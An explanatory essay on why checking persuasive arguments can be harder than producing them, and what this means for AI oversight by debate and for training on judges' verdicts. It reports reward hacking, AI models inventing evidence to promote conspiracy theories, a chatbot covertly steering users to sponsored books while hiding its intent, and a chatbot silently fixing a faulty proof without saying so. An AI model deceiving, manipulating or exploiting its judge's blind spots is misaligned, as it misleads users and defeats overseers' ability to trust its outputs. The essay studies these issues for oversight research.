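# Why checking a persuasive argument can be harder than producing one, and what this means for overseeing AI by debate

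## What producing and checking an argument involve

Several proposals for supervising advanced AI systems assume that judging an argument is easier than producing one. If so, people can oversee systems that know far more than they do, because the systems do the hard work and people only inspect the result. In one such proposal, debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a person decides which is right. The assumption is most reliable in puzzles and formal mathematics, and least reliable when someone has built an argument to persuade, since only one part may be flawed but the checker has to examine every part. Researchers disagree about how widely the assumption holds.

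Generation means producing an answer, an argument or a plan. Verification, or checking, means deciding whether one is correct.

### Hard to find, easy to check

In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is a product of smaller whole numbers, but he could not find them. At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in October 1903, the American mathematician F. N. Cole silently worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 on one side of the blackboard and 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 on the other, and the results matched. Finding the two factors had taken him "three years of Sundays", but a schoolchild could check them with one long multiplication.

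Sudoku is another example. *Oversight*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, uses it to introduce the two terms. The solver tries many candidates, but the checker only has to read the 27 rows, columns and boxes.

Computer scientists sort problems by how the work grows with the problem's size. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than *n*ᵏ for some fixed *k*, where *n* is the size of the input. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. More exactly, a yes-or-no question *q* belongs to NP if there is a quick test *V* such that the right answer is yes exactly when some short piece of evidence *x* makes *V*(*q*, *x*) accept. For Cole's number, *q* could be "does it have a factor between one and a billion?", *x* would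 be 193,707,721, and *V* would be a division.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* gives a more everyday example. A university has 400 applicants for 100 dormitory places, and a list of pairs who must not both get in. There are roughly 10⁹⁶ ways to choose the hundred, more than there are atoms in the known universe. Yet anyone can check a proposed hundred by comparing its 4,950 pairs with the list. The P versus NP question is whether such problems are as hard to solve as they look. Most researchers expect they are, but as of December 3, 2026 nobody had proved it.

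NP guarantees short evidence only for a yes answer. A colleague might instead report that *no* acceptable hundred exists. Nobody knows of a short piece of evidence that would always prove such a report, because it is about every possible choice. "There is nothing wrong with this plan" is the same kind of claim, since it covers every possible flaw.

### Wei's account of easy and hard checks

Most tasks that people give to AI systems lie outside complexity theory, and the gap between solving and checking them varies widely. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei ranks tasks by how hard they are to check compared with doing them. Sudokus and crosswords are easier to check than to solve. Wei puts the code behind a site like Instagram in the same group, because engineers need years to write it but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Checking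 takes about as much work as doing for tasks such as adding two 900-digit numbers or following someone else's data-processing program. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

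How easy a task is to check depends on which claim about the result is in dispute. In the Instagram example, a user can see that the photos load, but checking that the site is secure is harder. As CeSIA points out, the verifier has to rule out every security hole, because an attacker needs only one.

Preparation can also move a task along Wei's scale by making answers easier to check. Anyone with an answer key can mark a competition mathematics problem at a glance, and a programmer with good test cases can check code without reading it. Someone who knows what a right answer looks like has to prepare the key or the tests in advance.

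From this Wei derives what he calls verifier's law: the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Five properties make a task verifiable:

- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
- the check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond a bare pass or fail.

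As evidence, Wei observes that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far. But Wei also notes that a benchmark without those properties would have had trouble becoming popular, which weakens this evidence. There is better evidence from mathematics. In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of a 1979 conjecture about a simpler relative of P versus NP, and both proofs were confirmed in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Readers who trust Lean need only check that it verified the statement they care about.

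### What changes when the argument is built to persuade

A persuasive argument is one that leads its audience to accept a conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. Unlike a filled-in sudoku, it has no fixed test. The rules of sudoku are the same for everyone and don't change when the person checking is tired. When a consultant argues that a hospital should change its supplier, the only test is the reader's judgment of whether the reasons are sound.

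In the notation above, the reader now takes the place of *V*. The definition of NP requires that *V* accept some *x* exactly when the right answer is yes, so *V* never accepts evidence for a false claim. Nothing guarantees this of a human reader. If some wording would make this particular reader accept a false conclusion, a skilled enough writer can search for it.

Omissions also make arguments hard to check. Unlike an empty cell in a sudoku, a fact missing from an argument may leave no visible gap. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who is persuaded, on good grounds, to serve a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Every sentence in the argument for the meal may be true, but the listener needs a fact from outside the argument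 to see the problem.

Checking also becomes harder as the number of places where an error could be grows. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask when a user's spot checks on an AI's claim amount to evidence for it. Their example is a conference schedule that an AI declares free of conflicts. If the schedule has to meet *J* requirements and the organiser checks one at random, the check will expose a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/*J*, whatever the AI replies. This guarantee is small when there are many requirements. If there are 200 and the schedule violates only one, the organiser has to check 190 different requirements for a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault. For most persuasive arguments, nobody can list everything that might be wrong, so nobody can calculate how much evidence a passed check provides. Zhang and colleagues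 do not count questions that merely ask for clarification as evidence, however reassuring the answers.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Manipulation changes someone's belief by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness in their judgment, instead of by giving them reasons they can inspect. El-Sayed and colleagues treat it as one of two kinds of persuasion. The other is rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, however, Simon (2026) uses "persuasion" only for the honest kind.

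Telling manipulation from legitimate influence is harder in a real conversation. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a fitness coach cites solid research on exercise while shaming the client's body. Philosophers have defined manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery and as pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises the possibility that people can manipulate others even with accurate information, by choosing what to present. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

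The distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is of limited help to someone who only has to decide whether a conclusion is true. An honest adviser who has never heard of the child's allergy and a dishonest one who conceals it can write exactly the same paragraph, so a filter that caught every manipulative sentence would let both through. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes rational persuasion as succeeding only when the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny. That is a fair standard for the speaker's conduct, but how well it protects the listener depends on how good that scrutiny is.

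### Why AI developers need judges

This matters in practice because developers train AI models on verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. In a newer variant, a language model supplies the verdicts instead of people. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think this variant could become the main way to refine models on tasks without an answer key, such as summarising long documents or doing open-ended research. They also think developers may use each generation of models to judge the next, which would make the judge weaker than the model it judges.

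Training strengthens whatever the judge approves of, including what it approves of by mistake. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that if human raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training on their ratings teaches a model to sound truthful, but not necessarily to be truthful. Verifier's law also applies to the judge's mistakes. Occasional random mistakes average out over thousands of examples, but training can find and amplify a mistake that the model can reliably provoke. Researchers call the result reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through errors in how the reward is given, without doing the task well.

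In his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike observed that AI progress keeps increasing the difficulty of the tasks models can do, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays the same. For example, an AI might write an entire codebase with subtle bugs, and people have never been good at finding all the bugs in code. Ordinary users are in a similar position when, as Zhang and colleagues put it, language models give them arguments they could not have produced themselves.

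Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a more capable AI system. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gave the standard definition of the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. An older definition, from 2016, emphasizes the scarcity of human attention. So far the field consists mostly of theory and experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

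*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, a procedure in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge and are rewarded for winning. Researchers compare it with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer, with no opponent, and the judge questions it. In both procedures, the judge is the person or weaker model that decides which answer or side to accept.

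Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, and they assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the consultant is never assigned a wrong answer to defend. This difference affects how to interpret the results, because debate outperforms consultancy more easily when the consultant is told to argue for a wrong answer.

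Leike's codebase example shows most clearly what an opponent might add. Searching thousands of lines for a bug is slow and unreliable. But if a second AI system identifies the line and supplies an input that makes the program fail, a programmer can confirm a bug they couldn't have found themselves. Cole's audience had the same advantage, because finding the factors had taken years but checking them only required following a multiplication.

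The second system may miss a flaw, or it may point the flaw out and the judge may still be unable to tell whether the objection is sound. Irving and colleagues allow that a flaw can be too hard to judge, and that a claim to have found one can itself be flawed. When a weaker judge rules on a stronger system's arguments, we therefore need to ask both who can find the flaw and whether the judge can recognise it once someone points it out.

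## The dispute over whether checking is easier than producing

Two AI alignment researchers, John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, have argued over these questions in public. Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal, expects people to be able to give AI systems a lot of difficult work and check the results. Wentworth thinks this optimism comes mostly from looking at problems where checking is easy.

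### A program that halts

A computer program halts if it eventually finishes instead of running forever. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth points out that writing a program that halts is trivial, since one that prints "hello" and stops will do, but no method can correctly decide in every case whether someone else's program halts.

Suppose a program *H* could read the code of any program and correctly report whether it halts. A programmer could then write a program *D* that runs *H* on *D*'s own code, then runs forever if *H* reports that *D* halts, and halts at once if *H* reports that *D* runs forever. Either way *H* is wrong about *D*, so no such *H* can exist.

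According to Wentworth, checking generally seems easier than producing because people who think about P and NP get used to problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. They can conclude only that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy. Wentworth suspects that everyday experience has the same bias, because people prefer to outsource work they can check.

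Some readers thought the comparison unfair because in complexity theory the checker receives evidence along with the answer, while Wentworth's program comes with none. One commenter gave the example of multiplying two large primes. Anyone can do the multiplication, but someone who sees only the result and has to decide whether it is a product of two primes faces the kind of work that took Cole three years of Sundays. If the sender includes the two primes, a computer can quickly confirm the claim.

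Another commenter pointed out that, with the right kind of evidence, checking a solution is never harder than producing one, because the checker can ignore what the producer sent and run the producer's own method. That is true in theory, but a person supervising a stronger AI system can't repeat the system's search, so this argument doesn't help with oversight.

The halting example therefore refutes the general claim that checking is easier than producing, but it doesn't show that checking is hard in the cases that matter for oversight. Christiano's replies rely on the fact that a producer who wants to be checked can usually make the checker's job much easier.

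### Christiano's replies

Christiano began with everyday cases in which checking is easier. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. Christiano thought a pile of sand would illustrate the same point as the halting example. Someone asked for a pile more than six inches tall can make one of twelve inches. A checker who receives a pile of 6.0000001 inches would need very precise instruments to verify its height, but can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, if someone asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops if it finds one, the right response is "try again".

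Wentworth answered that borderline cases were not the main problem. The halting problem is hard because the checker has to handle any input, and this becomes a serious difficulty when someone is searching for an input that will fool it. A reader who can't follow a step will ask for another attempt, but one who follows it and wrongly agrees has no reason to. A commenter on a later post by Wentworth thought such mistakes would be rare with a good reviewer, but admitted that some bugs still get through.

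Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about how good checking has to be. Wentworth argued that reviewing papers is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to find every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one led to a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty. In Christiano's view, delegation needs only a meaningful probability of catching fraud, a much lower standard than catching all of it.

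The right standard depends on what happens after a checker misses a fault. An employer who audits one expense claim in ten can keep fraud down, because the same people submit claims every month and the audits will probably catch a cheat eventually. Wentworth's later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), describes a case where catching most faults is little use. A company has 100 workers, each responsible for one part of an expensive product that can be launched only once and fails if any part is wrong. When it fails, a worker who made one small connector can't tell whether it caused the failure, and finding out would be a large project of its own.

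### Finding a security hole and confirming one

Christiano's most important reply concerns software security. The two agree that it is much harder to verify that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software. Christiano attributes nearly all of the difficulty to the attacker's advantage in choosing where to attack. But a correct report of a security hole is easy to confirm even when the hole was hard to find, as with the bugs in Leike's codebase. An overseer can therefore use AI systems to find the holes, and debate is one way to organise this.

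Christiano then asked for a counterexample, namely software with a hole so obscure that people would struggle to recognise it even with help. The natural place to look was the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write code that looks innocent but does something malicious. He had looked at some results and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once somebody pointed it out.

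Wentworth thought this weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice such counterexamples even if they were common. When shown a hole that is hard to confirm, they would struggle to tell that it was real. Wentworth also suggested that juries are unreliable partly because ordinary jurors can't tell whether a hole in one side's case is real, even after the other side's lawyer points it out. Another commenter noted that unreliable verdicts could instead come from courts explaining the rules badly or jurors ignoring them.

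Christiano had a better answer to the problem of unnoticed counterexamples. In software, someone who claims to have found a hole can prove it by breaking into the system, even if nobody follows the explanation. Researchers can therefore look for real holes that people take ten or a hundred hours to recognise. This makes the disagreement testable, at least for code. The arguments in the previous section, such as the consultant's report on whether a hospital should change its supplier, can't be tested this way.

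A different objection in the same thread, raised after Christiano had left the discussion, seems harder to answer. Suppose an AI system reports a hole in the code, the programmers repair it, and the system reports another. Each report is easy to confirm, but repeating this process never confirms that the code has no holes left. The programmers would have to trust the system when it finally reports nothing. The lack of a report is good evidence only if the system would have found any remaining hole and had a reason to report it.

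### Easier, or easy enough

In the 2024 post, Wentworth applied the argument to household goods. Wentworth expects that anyone who thoroughly researches an object at home, such as a keyboard, a refrigerator or a water bottle, will usually find flaws that would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to improve the product. Wentworth expects AI systems' work on alignment to disappoint people for the same reason.

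This example supports a different claim from the one Christiano defended. Finding a refrigerator's flaws takes far less work than designing a better one, so checking is still easier than producing, but it is too hard for a shopper with only an afternoon to spare. A commenter on the post similarly argued that anything can be improved with enough resources, but a buyer has limited resources for deciding and can still benefit from buying an imperfect product.

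Both claims matter for oversight. If checking is easier than producing, handing over work saves effort. But whether the judge reaches the right answer depends on whether that judge can check the argument in the time available. Checking could take a hundredth of the effort that went into the argument and still be more than the judge can manage. One reader remarked that many clever people disagree about whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers.

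### Familiar ground and hidden flaws

Persuasive arguments could be harder to check than the average case, partly because the producer chooses the material. Someone who writes a program can stick to techniques they understand well, as a commenter on the 2024 post observed, but someone who checks other people's programs has to deal with whatever they receive. An author who wants to persuade can go further and choose material that the reader doesn't know.

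Checkers can reduce this advantage by restricting what they accept. Most websites don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code that web pages are written in, because harmless HTML is easy to write but hard to tell from harmful HTML. They offer a simpler format in which visitors can do less damage. A judge can likewise insist on short steps, plain language and quotations from a shared document. But some true conclusions have no simple argument, and the judge will have to reject those too.

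The attacker's advantage that Christiano described in software also applies to arguments, and an example shows how much it matters in long ones. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and fails if any of them fails. The checker reads every step and rejects the argument if any step looks wrong. Assume, for illustration, that the checker misjudges 5 per cent of steps at random, whether they are sound or faulty. A fully sound argument passes only if the checker clears all 100 steps, and the probability of that is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

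Now suppose an opponent names one step and the checker judges only that step. If the argument has a faulty step and the opponent names it, the checker is right 95 per cent of the time.

| How the checker works | Chance that a sound argument passes | Chance that an argument with one faulty step passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all 100 steps, misjudging 5% | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| Reads all 100 steps, misjudging 1% | 37% | 0.4% |
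| Rules on one step named by an opponent, misjudging 5% | 95% | 5% |

The checker who reads every step lets through fewer bad arguments, but only by rejecting almost everything. If the checker misjudges 5 per cent of steps, sound long arguments fail 99.4 per cent of the time and flawed ones 99.97 per cent, so a rejection is almost no evidence of a flaw. This is a problem for Christiano's "try again", because a checker who sends back whatever looks doubtful will send back nearly all the honest work when arguments are long. To pass a sound argument 95 per cent of the time, the checker could misjudge only about one step in 2,000.

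The example depends heavily on the checker's mistakes being random. If they are, the checker can judge each step five times and go with the majority. This raises the chance of passing a sound argument to about 89 per cent, but it takes 500 judgments instead of one. People's mistakes are often not random, however. If the checker always misjudges the same five steps, rereading them won't help, and an opponent who knows which they are can defeat a sound argument every time by naming one. The author of a false argument can also hide the flaw where the checker is known to be weak. So the 95 per cent in the last row holds only if the opponent can find the faulty step and nobody can exploit the checker's habits. In some arguments, neither side can name the faulty step.

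### Counting convincing texts

Another argument for pessimism is based on the number of possible texts. Of all the possible ten-page plans for solving a hard problem that would convince a particular reader, only some would work. Being right is an additional demanding condition, and in a large space of texts each such condition removes most of the candidates. If a million plans would convince the reader and a thousand of those would work, a system that searches only for convincing plans, with no other preference among them, has a one in a thousand chance of finding one that works.

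Counting texts leaves out how the author searches. The same count applies to honest human authors, whose plans come from the same million, yet when a careful engineer convinces other engineers, the plan isn't wrong 999 times in 1,000. The engineer looked for something that would work and then explained it, rather than drawing at random from everything that would convince.

The argument also leaves out how well the reader can check. A reader with a month and several expert critics would reject many plans that seemed convincing after an hour, so the number of convincing plans would fall below a million while the number of good ones stayed at roughly a thousand. At some point, doing the work properly becomes the easiest way to pass. For example, someone selling a computer chip that has to pass every test a buyer can run will probably have to build one that works.

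The counting argument still points to a real problem with training on a judge's verdicts. An honest engineer wants to be right, which steers her search towards the thousand plans that work. The judge's approval alone can't steer the search that way, because the judge would approve all million plans. Developers would have to either make the author care about being right or make the judge harder to convince.

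### Kempe's proof

Mathematicians accepted one false proof for eleven years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, announced a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. The proof won Kempe great acclaim, according to the University of St Andrews' *The four colour theorem*, but in 1890 Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, showed that it was wrong.

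Kempe's method relies on the fact that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. The method sets that country aside, colours the rest of the map, and then puts the country back. If its neighbours already used all four colours, Kempe freed one of those colours by swapping. For example, swapping red and green throughout a connected patch made up only of red and green countries leaves the map properly coloured.

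In Kempe's last case, the country has five neighbours and a single swap may not be enough, so Kempe made two at once, one in a patch of blue and green countries and one in a patch of blue and yellow countries. Either swap is harmless alone, but the two patches can touch, and then a green country and a neighbouring yellow country both turn blue. Heawood drew a map on which this happens.

In *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*, Sipka suggests why nobody noticed the flaw in Kempe's proof. Kempe's sixteen diagrams were all fairly simple, and none showed the method applied to a complicated map. His paper was also almost entirely prose, well written but difficult to verify.

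Both sides of the dispute can cite Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years without finding the flaw in one part of it, as Wentworth would expect. Once Heawood had drawn his map, anyone could confirm the flaw by carrying out the two swaps, as Christiano would expect, and Kempe himself reported the error to the London Mathematical Society. Kempe's mistake was honest, and someone who wanted to deceive those readers could have hidden a flaw better. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken finally proved the theorem in 1976, using 1,200 hours of computer time.

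### A proof that nobody has to find convincing

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper for people to read. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day.

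They could do this because the proof is formal. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called a kernel does the checking, and neither the quality of the prose nor the author's reputation affects the result. Length, which was damaging in the 100-step example, adds only computer time. When the mathematician Michael Rubinstein repeated the check, as described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), an independently written kernel went through 1,484,729 declarations without an error. A person who wrongly flagged one declaration in a million would reject a sound proof of that size about 77 per cent of the time.

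On the same day, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted another attempt at the same problem, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and that another mathematician had been reading for months. Torres notes that about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the draft that they had found with the help of AI models. This fits Christiano's prediction that AI systems will help people find flaws in ordinary arguments, but people still have to judge whether each reported problem is real, which they did not have to do for the Lean proof.

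With formal checking, a reader no longer has to be persuaded by the proof, but still has to know what the computer proved. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A different mistake could make the formal version of a famous conjecture trivially true, and the computer would accept the proof.

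The risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already contained a statement of it that experts had examined. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Other cases are less clear. A company called Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. In about 38 of 290 papers that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

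A formal proof may also fail to show that the written argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true statement about a cubic polynomial with a faulty proof, and asked it to write that proof in Lean. The chatbot fixed the mistake without saying so and returned a correct proof. They also found mismatches between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean version requires five. They claim only that the Lean code can't show that OpenAI's paper is right, not that the paper is wrong. If Kempe had been able to submit his flawed proof of the four-colour theorem this way, a helpful enough system might have returned a valid proof and left the error in his paper.

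The kernel can also contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers, which Lean accepted because of a bug. De Moura reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the disproof also passed a slightly outdated version of an independent kernel, which had an unrelated bug. As can happen with a human reader, a search had turned up evidence that made the checker accept a false claim. But the kernel was much easier to repair than a reader's blind spot, which nobody can fix in an hour and then correct in every other reader. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report, and by October they had added a kernel with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. De Moura acknowledges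 in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that the proof doesn't cover bugs in the software that runs the kernel.

People can't use this route for most of the arguments they need to judge. In the 2024 post, Wentworth imagines an AI that supplies a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator best fits a buyer's long-term values. A computer could check every step. But the proof would have to start from assumptions about what the buyer values, and Wentworth doubts that anyone understands their own values well enough to tell whether those assumptions are correct.

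## One persuasive AI in conversation with a person

Most arguments people have to judge are in ordinary language, and a growing number come from AI systems. The simplest way to judge them is consultancy, where a person talks with one AI that has no opponent. Persuasion researchers have run large experiments on similar conversations to measure how much an AI can change people's views and, in some cases, whether people notice that it is misleading them.

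### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

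The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers, 87 of the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 competitive debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In the third experiment, the AI faced 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

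| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters used a coaching tool for eight hours. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had changed minds, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They did not become significantly more persuasive.

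An elite debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. People who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group.

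### More claims than anyone can check

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the amount of information it supplied. At full speed it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when they slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent, so false claims seem to have helped too.

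Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds, and the listener also has to spend some of that time reading and replying. Looking up one figure about immigration or health spending would usually take longer. The listener could check one claim properly, but would learn little about the other 36.

Listeners seem to have had almost no sense of which persuaders were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues asked them whether the persuader had lied or made things up, and compared their answers with an automated fact-check. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

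The evidence that the AI won by overwhelming people is incomplete. The researchers changed the length and speed of the messages together, so nobody knows which mattered more. They also can't tell whether each extra claim makes the case a little more persuasive, whether a long list is more likely to contain the one argument that moves a particular listener, or whether people treat the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. Opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade quickly, but the AI's effect did not fade faster than the human persuaders'.

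A more basic limit is that policy questions have no known correct answer, so someone whose support for a proposal rises by 13 points may have learned something or been misled. To test whether an AI can lead people to false conclusions as easily as to true ones, researchers need questions with known answers.

### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against the theory. A fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true.

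The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards intact, had similar effects in the second experiment, lowering belief by 12.9 points and raising it by 11.9. One participant initially put the chance that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour at 49 per cent, then raised it to 99 per cent after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

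People whom the AI had misled also tended to think well of it. In the first experiment, they gave it 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, compared with 5.14 from people who had heard the case against their theory. They also rated its arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI increased more. Ratings were similar in the second experiment, though the difference in trust was too small to be sure of. But when Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments, keeping only conversations where the AI did as instructed, they reported higher ratings for the AI that argued against the theory. The finding about ratings is therefore less secure than the one about belief.

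The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth, people wrote a social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theory made them much more willing to share a post opposing it, while arguments for it had little effect on what they would share, even though both kinds of argument changed private beliefs about equally.

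Corrections worked well. Straight after the first experiment, participants learned that the AI had misled them, and a second AI rebutted each of its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The participant with the aircraft trails went from 99 per cent to 10. People who hadn't found the errors themselves could evidently accept corrections, as Christiano would expect. But the second AI had already identified the errors and was telling the truth about them, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to a misleading correction.

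Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments also helped, as Costello and colleagues found in their third experiment. It remained about as effective at arguing against the theories, but when told to argue for them, it now raised belief by only 4.6 points. This was partly because in 15 per cent of these conversations it failed to argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it once it began setting out the facts.

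In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 did this without any such instruction. When told to promote the theory and allowed to invent evidence, it mostly argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by between 16 and 23 points. Developers can therefore make a model much less willing to mislead people. This offers only limited reassurance for oversight, because a judge is there to catch a system whose honesty is in doubt, and an instruction to be honest only works on a system that follows it.

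### How often people notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) directly measured whether people can tell that an AI is steering them. The researchers invited 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep, after secretly marking a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. A sponsored book was the choice of 61.2 per cent of people who talked to a chatbot instructed to promote those books, compared with 22.4 per cent of people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, which is about what chance would produce.

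Afterwards the researchers asked whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, towards which books.

| What the chatbot did | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted sponsored books | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

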